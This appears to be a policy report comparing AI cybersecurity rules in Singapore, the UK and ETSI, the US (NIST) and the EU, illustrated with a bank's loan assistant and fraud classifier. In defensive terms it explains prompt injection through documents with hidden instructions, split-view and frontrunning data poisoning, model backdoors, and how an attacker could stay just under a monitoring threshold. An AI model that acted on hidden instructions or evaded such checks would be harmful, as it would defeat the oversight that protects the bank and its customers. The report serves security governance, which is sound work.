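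Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates the technology and media sectors, gives examples of such decisions in its voluntary framework for agents. According to The Star's *Singapore launches framework to safeguard against rogue AI agents* (2026), IMDA advises organisations to define checkpoints that require human intervention, for example when an agent attempts an irreversible action, such as permanently deleting data, or when a delivery agent chooses a route twice as long as its median distance. The first checkpoint is the better defence against an attacker because it applies regardless of why the agent attempts the deletion. A numerical threshold catches mistakes well, but an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it, for example by keeping each route at 1.9 times the median.

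The Addendum also includes advice for bought-in services, where an owner may have no diagram to trace. The owner can treat the whole service as one step in the graph, and treat all of its output as tainted if any of its input is untrusted. This is crude but safe, and it lets the owner focus on the connections it does control, which are the data the service can read and what its account may do in the bank's other systems. To draw a finer map, the bank can ask the supplier which tools the agent can call, whether it keeps memory between customers, and whether untrusted text can reach the model that plans. If the supplier will not answer, the bank has a reason to keep the agent's permissions narrow.

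AmChamSG also asked CSA to refer to ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and to align its requirements on personal data with existing cybersecurity certifications. This would benefit AmChamSG's members by giving them fewer separate schemes to follow. But a management standard mainly covers how an organisation documents and reviews its decisions, so certification would not show whether the bank had left an arrow out of its diagram.

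### Personal agents and guidance from other countries

The Addendum assumes that an organisation chooses an agent and maps its workflow, but individuals install many agents without their organisation doing either. OpenClaw, for example, is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and can operate the user's files, messages and online accounts. In May 2026 CSA issued an advisory about OpenClaw and similar agents. *Singapore warns of cybersecurity risks from autonomous AI agents*, an article from the digital-policy news service Digital Watch, lists the safeguards CSA recommended to organisations. They include giving agents a narrow scope and their own credentials, changing those credentials regularly, using intermediary software to enforce policy, requiring human approval for irreversible actions, and testing before deployment whether an agent can do things it shouldn't. CSA also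 told organisations to be ready to restore a compromised system from a known good copy.

These measures suit a level 3 agent like OpenClaw because they assume untrusted text will reach the model, and they limit what happens next. They do not require the owner to trace anything. CSA noted that variants of OpenClaw had appeared, including one from NVIDIA, and advised organisations to evaluate whether these met their security needs, because safeguards for agents were still maturing.

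On 6 November 2026 CSA, IMDA and the Government Technology Agency, which builds the government's digital services, published advice for individual users. The *Joint Advisory by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore* (2026) covers the safe and secure use of personal AI agents. Someone who runs such an agent at home is in effect the system owner, but has no security team and is unlikely to map the agent's workflow. The agent may have access to that person's email, calendar and shopping accounts. Personal agents also affect employers. If a loan officer connects one to a work mailbox, the bank's workflow gains a step that is missing from its map, and the mailbox receives untrusted text all day.

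Other governments have also moved from general AI guidance to guidance on agents. Digital Watch's *Joint cybersecurity agencies publish guidance on secure adoption of agentic AI* describes a 2026 document by agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The document covers security risks specific to agents, good practice for securing them and preparation for future threats. Singapore did not co-author it, although CSA had co-sealed the earlier Australian guidance on AI supply chains. Both the joint guidance and the Addendum are meant for organisations adopting agents. A bank with offices in Singapore and London could reasonably use the workflow map it draws for CSA's method to decide where to apply the joint guidance's recommended practices.

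## Minimum requirements: the UK code and the European standard

Singapore's guidance lets each organisation decide which controls to adopt, so it sets no fixed minimum. The British government wanted a minimum that buyers and assessors could check. It turned advice that security agencies had written jointly in 2023 into a voluntary code, then submitted the code to a standards body. Most changes to the requirements came during the British consultation, and the later steps mainly gave the text more authority.

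### From joint advice to a European Standard

In November 2023, Britain's NCSC and its American counterpart, CISA, published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023), which also published the guidelines, says they are mainly for providers whose AI systems use hosted models or external interfaces. The guidelines were voluntary.

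The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the British ministry responsible for AI policy, based a draft code on these guidelines in May 2024. DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* set out 12 principles, divided into numbered provisions, most of which name who has to act. The ministry received 123 responses and published the final Code of Practice, which only the British government had to approve, on 31 January 2025.

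DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) explains the changes. The ministry added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models, and extended the definition of "developer" to anyone who adapts a model. It also changed how demanding several provisions were:

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Final code, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff training material | Review at least every six months | Review regularly |
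| Restoring a system after an attack | Operators shall be able to return to a known good state | Operators should ensure this is possible |
| Public training data | Developers shall check that it will not compromise security | Developers shall document where it came from and how they used it |
| Testing | Should include red teaming (simulated attacks) or similar | Should use independent, skilled testers |
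| Digital fingerprints of model files | Should appear in the documentation | Developers shall release them with shared components |
| Safeguards around a model's outputs | Shall include non-AI components and processes | Systems should allow human oversight |

The change to public training data was realistic, since no developer can inspect every page of a web-sized dataset. The last change in the table is harder to defend, because OWASP and the NCSC's own David C recommend using ordinary code around a model to protect against prompt injection, and a person overseeing a fast agent is a weaker substitute. The final code still requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems.

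DSIT then took the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), one of three European standards bodies recognised by the EU. ETSI's committee on securing AI, whose members include government bodies and security experts, had to agree on the text. ETSI published it in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, which contains 13 principles and 72 "trackable principles" beneath them (ETSI, 2025).

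A European Standard needs wider agreement because national standards bodies consult on the draft and vote. For EN 304 223, that process ran from 8 September to 8 December 2025, when ETSI adopted the standard. In Slovenia, the public enquiry closed on 30 November and the national edition appeared on 6 January 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2026). National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

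The wording changed little as the British code became a European Standard. The specification recommended monitoring a model's internal states where operators and developers "feel" this would help security, and the European Standard drops the reference to what they feel. ETSI's definitions also link the British roles to those in the EU's AI Act. A company that adopted the British code early would therefore have had little to redo, as DSIT had predicted.

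### Seventy-two provisions and who must meet them

The final text, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also contains 72 numbered provisions, counting sub-provisions separately. They fall under 13 principles in five phases. Forty-nine provisions contain "shall", and the other 23 contain only "should".

| Phase and principle | Mainly for | Provisions | With "shall" |
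|---|---|---|---|
| **Design** | | **26** | **18** |
| 1. Raise awareness of threats | Developers, operators, data custodians | 5 | 4 |
| 2. Design for security | Developers, operators | 9 | 8 |
| 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators | 7 | 5 |
| 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators | 5 | 1 |
| **Development** | | **31** | **22** |
| 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, operators, data custodians | 7 | 6 |
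| 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators | 6 | 5 |
| 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, data custodians | 6 | 6 |
| 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers | 6 | 3 |
| 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators | 6 | 2 |
| **Deployment** | | **5** | **4** |
| 10. Communicate with users and others affected | Named in each provision | 5 | 4 |
| **Maintenance** | | **8** | **3** |
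| 11. Provide updates and mitigations | Developers, operators | 4 | 2 |
| 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers, operators | 4 | 1 |
| **End of life** | | **2** | **2** |
| 13. Dispose of data and models | Developers, operators | 2 | 2 |

"Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The British code uses "may" to indicate that something is possible, while the European provisions use "can" instead. A single provision can contain both a requirement and a recommendation. For example, an organisation that works with an outside provider "shall" carry out due diligence and "should" ensure that the provider follows the standard.

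DSIT expects anyone who claims to follow the code to meet at least every "shall" provision. In its implementation guide, the UK Government also expects organisations to follow the recommendations, except any that do not apply to their type of model. A customer who wants the recommendations followed should therefore list them in the contract.

The difference between requirements and recommendations matters most after deployment. Operators "shall" log what the system and its users do, but only "should" analyse the logs. A bank could meet every monitoring requirement even if nobody looked at the logs until after a theft.

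ETSI assigns responsibilities to roles, and one organisation can hold several. A developer creates or adapts a model or system. A system operator deploys or maintains it. A data custodian controls data permissions and integrity. End-users are the employees and consumers who use the system, and "affected entities" are people and technologies that it affects less directly. The last two groups mostly receive information and protection, although end-users also share the duty to protect sensitive data.

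If the bank buys a finished assistant, it is a system operator. If it fine-tunes a supplier's model on its own loan files, it also becomes a developer and takes on the duties to document training data and provide dedicated development environments. A company that thinks of itself as a customer could easily miss these duties. The UK Government considers that firms that sell models without developing or deploying them probably fall outside its code.

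Some requirements are hard to interpret. Developers and operators must design systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", yet David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in a language model. ETSI also warns that AI systems carry a higher level of risk even after controls are in place. An assessor could reasonably take "withstand" to mean that a successful attack does limited damage, but a supplier and its customer could disagree about how much damage is acceptable. ETSI mentions indirect prompt injection in the introduction but in none of the 72 provisions, so the general requirements on attacks and permissions have to cover it.

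### What complying looks like

Most of the provisions would suit any software, but a few deal with problems that ordinary software does not have. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) shows how different organisations might meet the provisions. Its examples are a chatbot built on an outside model, a fraud detector, a commercial language model and an open-access model from a small organisation.

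Developers who train on public data must document how they obtained it, where it came from and how they used it. ETSI requires this because people usually discover poisoned data after training, if at all. It recommends recording at least the source, such as a URL, and the date and time of collection. In the guide, the fraud-detection company also keeps contact details for the suppliers of commercial datasets, and the open-access project requires contributors to enter the source and time before it accepts their data.

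Suppose researchers report that an attacker altered pages on a finance forum between 3 and 9 March. A developer with a full log can find every page it collected from the forum that week and tell customers within hours whether their model might have been trained on altered pages. A developer that recorded only "public web text, collected in spring" could not do this, yet it has arguably met the requirement, because the more useful details are only recommended. Even a full log shows only that the developer visited a page during the attack. To know whether it collected the poisoned version, it would need a stored copy or a digital fingerprint of the page, and neither is on ETSI's list of minimum details.

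Developers should keep a log of changes to system prompts, the standing instructions that an application gives its model, because a few words of plain English can change what a system does. The guide suggests recording the date, the person responsible and a description of each change, and sending an alert when someone edits a prompt that contains safeguards. If an employee of the bank deleted the line telling the assistant never to discuss other customers, the log would show who did it and when, and an administrator would get the alert the same day.

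Programmers have kept similar logs of code changes for decades. But staff may edit prompts through a settings page that bypasses the usual review, and reading an edited prompt does not reveal all the effects of the change. The log is also less useful to the bank if the supplier keeps it, because under the standard developers "can" show it to operators and users but do not have to.

Developers should treat a major update to an AI system as a new version and repeat the security tests, because retraining can change a model's response to any input. In the guide, the chatbot's owner runs automated tests of its safeguards when moving to a new major version of the underlying model, and the fraud-detection company tests for evasion after retraining on new datasets.

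The bank might keep 500 attack attempts from earlier tests, including loan documents with hidden instructions. If 5 succeed against the current model and 20 against its replacement, the bank has a reason to delay the switch or reduce the assistant's permissions first. It can compare the models this way only if the supplier lets it try the new one in advance. ETSI recommends preview access and numbered versions of the interface for this purpose, but does not require them. It also does not define a "major" update, so a supplier could avoid the tests by calling its update minor.

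The guide is sometimes more lenient than the standard. The standard requires developers and operators to "re-run evaluations" on released models they intend to use, but the guide allows the chatbot's owner to consult outside evaluations instead. This is practical for a small shop with no security staff, but outside evaluations would be a poor basis for trusting a bank's assistant, since published tests will not include the bank's documents or tools.

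To protect privacy, the guide advises the chatbot's owner to log details such as times and session numbers, and to avoid storing full prompts unless they are anonymised or needed for troubleshooting. Investigators would then know when a hijacked assistant acted but might not have the text that hijacked it. The bank could keep suspicious inputs briefly under strict access controls, which would preserve the evidence without creating a permanent store of customers' details.

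### The case for a baseline, and the objections

DSIT argued that many organisations adopting AI don't know what security to expect from developers. In its survey of 350 British businesses that used or were considering AI, 39% had no specific security requirements for AI suppliers and another 33% were unsure. A common minimum gives these buyers a list of requirements to put in their contracts. It also helps careful suppliers show that their products are better than cheaper rivals, which is difficult when every supplier describes its product as secure.

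Small firms benefit if the list is short enough to follow and someone has worked out which requirements apply to them. ETSI publishes its standards free of charge, and the guide marks some measures as unnecessary in particular cases. For instance, a business whose chatbot uses an outside model has no model files to fingerprint, and under the guide it doesn't need to monitor the model's internal states. But 49 requirements are still a lot for a shop with three employees.

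There was little evidence that a baseline would prevent attacks. A risk assessment for DSIT found 22 examples of attacks on AI, only a few of them outside demonstrations. It linked weaknesses to poor design and development, which supports having requirements, but it did not compare organisations that followed such requirements with those that did not.

In the consultation, 80% of those who answered supported the plan for a code followed by a global standard, and 11% opposed it. Support for each principle ranged from 83% to 90%. These figures reflect only the views of those who chose to respond. Of the 72 organisations that gave the location of their headquarters, 54% were British and only 7%, or about five, came from elsewhere in Europe. The vote by national bodies was therefore an important check on a text that later became a European Standard.

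Respondents raised several objections:

- **Too little detail.** Only 45% thought the draft detailed enough, and 32% did not. DSIT described the 45% as a majority, which it was not, but responded to the criticism by commissioning the implementation guide.
- **Too much burden.** Some respondents found particular principles impractical, including those on supply chains and monitoring. DSIT removed fixed time limits and reduced the testing provisions, partly because no agreed international framework for red teaming existed.
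- **Another standard.** Some opponents saw no need for one, and others were confused by the number of British cybersecurity codes. DSIT replied that ETSI gives industry a key role, works quickly and publishes for free. It promised clearer explanations of how the codes fit together.
- **Too weak.** Others wanted the government to make the requirements compulsory immediately. DSIT preferred to build international agreement first, and had said earlier that it needed to understand the evidence better before regulating.
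- **Too few specialists.** Several respondents doubted that organisations could find people with the necessary skills. DSIT pointed to its training programmes and to a study that found many British firms offering relevant services.

The objections about detail and burden conflict, and moving the detail into a separate guide was a reasonable answer to both. The standard stays short, and ETSI can revise the examples more often. But the guide is optional, so a supplier can meet a vague requirement with much weaker measures than the guide suggests.

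The government's case was weakest on cost. Of the 65 organisations that answered the question, 62% expected financial or other effects, 15% expected none and 23% did not know. Very few supplied figures. DSIT published no estimate of its own but said it believed the impact of a successful attack outweighs the cost of good security.

That comparison leaves out the likelihood of an attack and how much the measures would reduce it. Suppose a small firm would spend £20,000 a year on compliance, and this would cut its yearly chance of a £500,000 loss from 3% to 1%. The firm would save an average of £10,000 a year, so it would lose money overall, even though one attack costs 25 times as much as a year's compliance. Customers and other firms might also benefit, which could justify the expense to the government. But DSIT had no figures for the cost of compliance or the reduction in risk, so it could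 not show that the benefits exceeded the costs.

### Legal force and conformity tests

The British code is voluntary, and *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, still describes it that way (Long, Blythe and colleagues, 2026). But an organisation that ignores it may break other laws, such as data protection law if an AI system exposes customers' records. In January 2025 the government said it would place binding requirements on the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models. That plan was separate from the code and would not cover most organisations that the code addresses, including the bank.

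The UK has a precedent for making such a code compulsory. It published a voluntary code for internet-connected consumer devices in 2018 and later built on it in the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act, which set enforceable requirements. AI would be harder to regulate in the same way because no test can prove that an assistant will withstand every hidden instruction, whereas a tester can check in minutes whether a camera comes with an easily guessed password.

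The European Standard is also voluntary for companies. The September 2026 deadlines applied only to national standards bodies, which had to adopt the text. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation connected with the standard. Meeting the standard therefore does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the EU's AI Act, whose harmonised standards are a separate project.

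DSIT promised to update the British code to match ETSI's text. In January 2026 the trade association techUK expected this "soon", but in May the page for DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) still listed no changes since publication. The delay has had little practical effect because the two texts are so similar, but a contract should still name the document and version it relies on.

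The lack of conformity tests is a more serious gap. The UK Government left verification out of its guide because standards bodies usually write a separate specification for it. ETSI wrote one for consumer devices, and Germany's cybersecurity authority says its method makes test results comparable, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’*. For AI, the European Standard refers readers to another specification, TS 104 216, for ways to evaluate systems against the standard's provisions. In January 2026, a month after ETSI published the standard, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described that specification as still in development.

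TS 104 008, which ETSI (2026) announced the same month, sets out a general method for checking AI systems continuously as they change. It covers quality, safety, transparency and governance as well as security, and supports the monitoring duties in the AI Act. It is separate from the specification for testing against EN 304 223, though the two are easy to confuse.

Without a shared test, one assessor might accept a written policy as evidence that a supplier limits its assistant's permissions, while another might try to make the assistant open a forbidden file. A bank that wants the stronger assurance can use its contract to require the training-data log, the list of permissions, and the results of test attacks on the version it is about to install.

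## The United States: adding AI to existing security controls

NIST, the US standards agency, is adding guidance on AI to two security documents that many organisations already use, whereas Britain and ETSI wrote a separate list of requirements for AI. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists the results a security programme should achieve, such as limiting access to authorised people. *Special Publication 800-53* is a catalogue of controls for achieving them. NIST goes through the entries in both and states what, if anything, changes when a system contains an AI model.

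The main argument for this method, given in NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, is that the security of an AI system depends heavily on the computers it runs on, and many organisations already have procedures for applying the 800-53 controls and assessing whether they work. For example, a bank that audits its employees' access rights every year could add its AI assistant to the same audit.

### The Cyber AI Profile

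A "community profile" applies the Cybersecurity Framework to a particular setting and ranks the results that matter most there. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, published a preliminary draft for AI in December 2025. Version 2.0 of the Framework has six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. These contain 106 subcategories, and the draft covers each one from three angles:

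- **Secure** means protecting AI systems, their supply chains, and the data and infrastructure they rely on.
- **Defend** means using AI for cyber defence, for example to sort through security alerts.
- **Thwart** means resisting attacks carried out with AI, such as convincing fake emails.

Only Secure is mainly about attacks on AI systems. Defend partly overlaps with it, because an AI tool that guards a network is also a target, and the draft includes advice on protecting these tools from manipulation.

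Each subcategory has a priority for each angle: 1 for high, 2 for moderate and 3 for "foundational", which means generally important but less urgent. If AI raises no special issue, the entry reads "standard cybersecurity practices apply". These are some of the entries for Secure:

| Existing subcategory | What NIST adds for AI systems | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Manage identities and credentials | Give AI systems their own accounts, so that staff can trace their actions | 1 |
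| Limit access permissions | Consider new policies for AI systems, because they can interact unpredictably | 1 |
| Protect stored data | No new measures, but greater importance because models depend on data | 1 |
| Protect data in use | Treat a model as being as sensitive as the data it learned from and can reach | 1 |
| Keep backups | Include validated models and clean training data | 2 |
| Prevent unauthorised software from running | Restrict, isolate or forbid code that agents execute | 2 |
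| Check that hardware and software are authentic | No new methods, but greater importance because buyers cannot see inside suppliers' tools | 2 |
| Prepare incident plans | Plan how to reduce a model's access and restore an earlier version | 3 |
| Assess critical suppliers before buying | Nothing | 3 |

The entry on data in use explains how AI differs from ordinary software. A conventional database query returns the fields that a programmer specified, but an AI search returns whatever is closest in meaning to the question, which makes it harder to control what the search shares. If a loan officer asks the bank's assistant for "cases like this one", the closest match might be a file she has no right to see, so the document store's own check on her access rights still matters.

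The entry on stored data is less convincing. Megas and colleagues write that models "will not train well" if someone tampers with their data, and that the remedies are encryption and backups, as for other software. But a model can train well and still contain a backdoor. Encryption doesn't protect against documents that an attacker poisoned before the bank collected them, and backups would include those documents too.

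Megas and colleagues acknowledge that setting priorities is subjective and that organisations may rank the subcategories differently. A bank that buys its assistant should probably move supplier assessment up from priority 3, because it depends heavily on its supplier.

The Profile is unfinished. Public comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held further working sessions in April and May. In autumn 2026, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments". The page's new name came after an executive order of 29 September replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as announced in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The December draft keeps its old title.

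### How an overlay adapts a control

The Profile describes results, so an engineer still needs to know what to configure. NIST plans to provide that guidance through "overlays", each of which selects controls from SP 800-53 and adapts them to a particular kind of system. The five planned use cases are generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents working together, and the work of AI developers.

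NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 and hoped to publish the first draft overlay for comment early in the fiscal year starting that October. In January 2026 it issued an annotated outline for predictive AI and moved the target for the full draft to between April and June. NIST's project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed nothing newer than the outline when it was updated on 20 October 2026. NIST plans to cover agents last and to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. A bank will therefore have to wait for an overlay for its assistant, but it can already use the outline for its fraud classifier.

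In the outline, NIST (2026) describes how it builds an overlay:

1. It matches the attacks in its own taxonomy to controls in SP 800-53.
2. It identifies which of those controls an organisation should already have. For this it assumes that the organisation applies NIST's "moderate" baseline, a standard selection of controls for systems whose failure would cause serious but not catastrophic harm.
3. It tailors each control by changing the requirement, filling in a blank that the catalogue leaves to the organisation, or adding to the explanation.

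Take AC-06, on least privilege. In the general catalogue, it requires an organisation to give users, and programs acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. The outline keeps this requirement and explains how it applies to models, data pipelines and AI agents. NIST suggests separate identities for the programs that train a model, run it and monitor it, each restricted to specific data, model files and computing resources. For the bank's fraud classifier, the result might be:

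| Program | What it may read | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Past applications and their outcomes | The next version of the model |
| Live classifier | The approved model and the current application | The fraud score for that application |
| Monitoring | Scores and logs | Its own alerts |

An intruder who took over the live classifier, which handles files from strangers, could not poison the training data. The intruder could still copy the model, because the classifier has to read it to work. The bank's auditors can check this with their usual methods, by comparing each account's permissions with its job and trying an action the system should refuse.

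RA-05, the catalogue's control on vulnerability scanning, lets each organisation decide how often to scan. In the overlay, NIST proposes scanning when the system is deployed, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at intervals based on risk. If the bank retrains its classifier every month and counts that as a significant change, it would scan at least twelve times a year, which suits the way AI systems change better than an annual scan would.

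### Where software controls fit badly

The outline covers 11 controls. NIST adds explanation to all of them and fills in a blank for one, but leaves the requirements themselves unchanged. Organisations' existing procedures therefore remain valid, but an auditor who checks only the requirement could pass an AI system without considering the new advice.

For some controls, explaining how they apply to AI is not enough. A vulnerability scan usually looks for known flaws in installed software, so the bank could scan on schedule, fix every flaw in its libraries and still run a model with a backdoor in its weights.

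Another example is SI-03(08), on detecting unauthorised commands. NIST advises checking incoming data for system commands "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified". This works for a classifier that accepts only numbers, because ordinary code can reject everything else. But one of the outline's two use cases is a system that screens job applicants' CVs. If such a system used a language model, David C's objection to treating prompt injection like SQL injection would apply. If NIST applied the same advice to generative AI, organisations might get credit in an audit for a filter that attackers could easily bypass.

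SA-15(01), on quality metrics, fits models better. NIST suggests measuring resilience against known types of attack, and expects organisations not to deploy a model until it meets the levels they set. These measurements test how the model behaves, but their value depends on the level the organisation chooses. A bank that required its classifier to catch 60% of altered applications could pass the same control as one that required 95%.

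That control is also outside the moderate baseline, as are six of the 11 in the outline, so even an organisation with a mature audit programme may have new work to do. A small firm that has never used SP 800-53 faces a much larger task, because the baseline NIST assumes contains nearly 300 controls and enhancements. NIST has asked for alternatives to assuming this baseline.

### What commenters told NIST

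The draft Profile received more than 1,400 comments. According to NIST (2026), the comments and a January workshop confirmed support for the project and showed that organisations need practical guidance that builds on existing security practices. Participants wanted help with managing risk across a whole organisation and with implementing particular measures. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that two of its initiatives, the Cybersecurity Coalition and the Hacking Policy Council, also supported creating a Profile.

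Two other requests, for a Profile that stays stable over time and for more specific guidance, such as use cases, are harder to satisfy together. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists both among the main themes, along with governance, AI's attack surfaces and consistent terms. A document with specific advice about current attacks goes out of date quickly, as the annex to Singapore's 2024 Guidelines did. Combining a general Profile with detailed overlays is a reasonable answer, but organisations will not benefit much until the overlays appear.

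It has also become harder to give participants the consistent terms they wanted. NIST's project pages now use "SI" while its earlier publications use "AI", so an organisation that uses both sources will have to explain to its staff that the two terms mean the same thing.

The Profile's wording also needs work. A reader could easily take "foundational" to mean "do this first", when it is the least urgent of the three levels. NIST devoted part of its April session to clarifying the priorities and considerations, according to its invitation (NIST, 2026).

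### The 2025 guidance on AI data

American agencies had already published more detailed advice on data in May 2025, when the NSA, CISA and FBI issued *AI Data Security* with cybersecurity agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The voluntary guidance covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift, in which the data a model receives gradually comes to differ from the data it was trained on.

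For the supply chain, the agencies recommend tracking where data came from and recording its path through the AI system in a signed log that people can add to but not delete from. They also recommend cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, which help against an attack called split-view poisoning. Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses, so each developer downloads the contents separately. If a listed site's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and put different content at the same address. When the dataset's curator publishes a hash of each original page, the developer can detect the substitution.

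Hashes do not help against "frontrunning", in which an attacker edits a site such as Wikipedia just before someone takes a snapshot of it for a dataset. The site's editors may reverse the change within minutes, but the snapshot keeps it, and the hash will match the poisoned text. A developer can reduce this risk by including only edits that have survived for some time.

The agencies recommend that organisations digitally sign the original data and that each person who revises it sign the new version, using methods that should withstand future quantum computers. If someone at the bank changed the labels on 300 old loan files from "default" to "repaid", the signature would show whose key approved the change, but not whether the new labels were correct, so the bank would still need to review changes that affect many records.

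Drift can happen without an attacker. If interest rates rise sharply, loan applicants may start to look different from those in the bank's training data, and its fraud classifier will make more mistakes. The agencies advise monitoring a model's inputs and outputs and retraining it on newer data. But poisoning can also degrade a model's performance, and retraining on recent data could then make it worse. Suppose the classifier's error rate rises from 3% to 6%. If it rises slowly over a year and affects every branch, drift is the more likely cause. A jump within a week after one supplier's data arrived would be more suspicious, and the bank should inspect that data before using it for training. A patient attacker could make changes slowly enough to look like drift, so the bank also needs the provenance records.

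This advice partly fills the gap in the Profile's entry on stored data by covering what happened to the data before it reached the organisation. But a bank usually has to rely on what its supplier says about the data used to build a language model.

### Who has to comply

Private companies do not have to follow the Profile, the overlays or the data guidance unless a contract or another rule requires it. However, KPMG (2026) suggests that regulators and others could use the Profile as a benchmark for diligence. After a breach, for instance, a regulator might ask the bank why it had neglected a result that NIST considers a high priority.

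Federal agencies have firmer duties because the Federal Information Security Modernization Act requires them to protect their information systems, and NIST's mandatory standards require them to apply a baseline of controls from SP 800-53. An agency's AI system is an information system, so these controls apply to it. The AI-specific advice is optional, since NIST states that organisations "are not required to use the provided overlays". An agency must therefore give an AI agent only the access it needs, but may decide for itself what access that is.

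In Executive Order 14306 of June 2025, the president gave the defence, homeland security and intelligence authorities until November 2025 to include AI vulnerabilities in their existing processes for managing software flaws. NIST uses the same method. Most of the other actions listed in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) have different aims, such as removing regulations, keeping ideological bias out of the AI that agencies use and countering varied state laws.

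Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) followed on 2 June 2026. It gave CISA 30 days to issue directives that speed up the defence of civilian agencies' systems. These directives are binding only on agencies and don't apply to companies. The order mainly aims to protect government and critical infrastructure, partly by giving defenders better AI tools, so most of it belongs under NIST's Defend and Thwart headings.

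The order creates a voluntary framework under which developers of the most capable models may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk protect the model while the government has it. The order lists protecting American intellectual property from theft among its policies, but it does not require developers to secure their own weights. It states that nothing in the section on these models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release.

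Congress went further for defence in Section 1512 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy on the security of AI systems. The policy must address threats including prompt injection, model tampering, model extraction, jailbreaks and supply-chain attacks. That list is more explicit about attacks on language models than Article 15 of the EU's AI Act.

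Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for contractors that develop, deploy, store or host certain AI technology for it. The framework must cover insider threats, tampering, the theft or accidental exposure of models and data, and supply-chain risks such as data poisoning. Congress wanted the framework to build on NIST's publications and the Pentagon's existing cybersecurity requirements for contractors, and to require more protection for the most capable systems.

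The framework binds contractors only once the Pentagon puts it into its procurement rules or a contract. Its requirements could then affect products sold to other customers, because a developer may find it cheaper to secure one version of a model than two. But a bank that bought the same model could not enforce those requirements unless its own contract included them.

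## Where securing AI is a legal duty

Most American companies can choose whether to follow NIST's advice on AI. The EU, China and Singapore back some of their security rules with penalties. The EU's rules apply to AI systems according to their purpose, China's to networks and public AI services, and Singapore's to the computers that keep essential services running. A bank's loan assistant could therefore be covered by one of these laws but not another.

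### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act has two main groups of high-risk systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, biometric identification and assessing people's creditworthiness. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts, and AI used as a safety component in these products can also be high-risk. The bank's assistant would probably be high-risk if it helped to decide on personal loans. The bank's fraud classifier would not, because the entry on credit exempts systems that detect financial fraud. Fraudsters have an obvious reason to attack the classifier, but the Act categorises systems by the harm they could do to people.

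Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, they must also include measures against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

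These measures should "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks. The bank could guard against poisoned loan files by restricting who edits them (prevent) and comparing each retrained model with the last one (detect). If it found a problem, it could withdraw the new model (respond) and retrain it on a clean copy of the data (resolve). The bank could also limit an attack's consequences (control for), for example by having staff decide all large loans.

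The word "appropriate" lets Article 15 cover both a hospital scanner and a program that sorts CVs, but it leaves a company unsure whether its tests are enough. Because the cybersecurity requirement refers to "unauthorised third parties", an agent that deletes files by mistake has a robustness problem, not a cybersecurity problem. The phrase also makes it hard to classify an employee who poisons files he is allowed to edit.

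The provider has the main duty. This is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or uses it under its own name. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system is a "deployer", which must follow the provider's instructions, oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the bank instead buys a general assistant and uses it to assess borrowers' creditworthiness, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

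The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, adds detail on what the original supplier must then give the bank: technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. These duties do not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. A bank that overlooks such a clause could have to meet all of Article 15's requirements without the information it needs to do so.

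### Proving compliance

Before selling or using a high-risk system, the provider must document how the system meets the Act and sign a declaration of conformity. For most Annex III uses, including credit scoring, the provider does its own assessment. Only biometric systems in that annex may need an outside assessor.

Following a harmonised standard makes the provider's task easier because it creates a presumption of conformity. Suppose a regulator doubts that a provider tested its credit-scoring system properly. If the provider followed a harmonised standard on testing, the regulator has to show why the system still falls short. Otherwise, the provider has to justify its own choice of tests.

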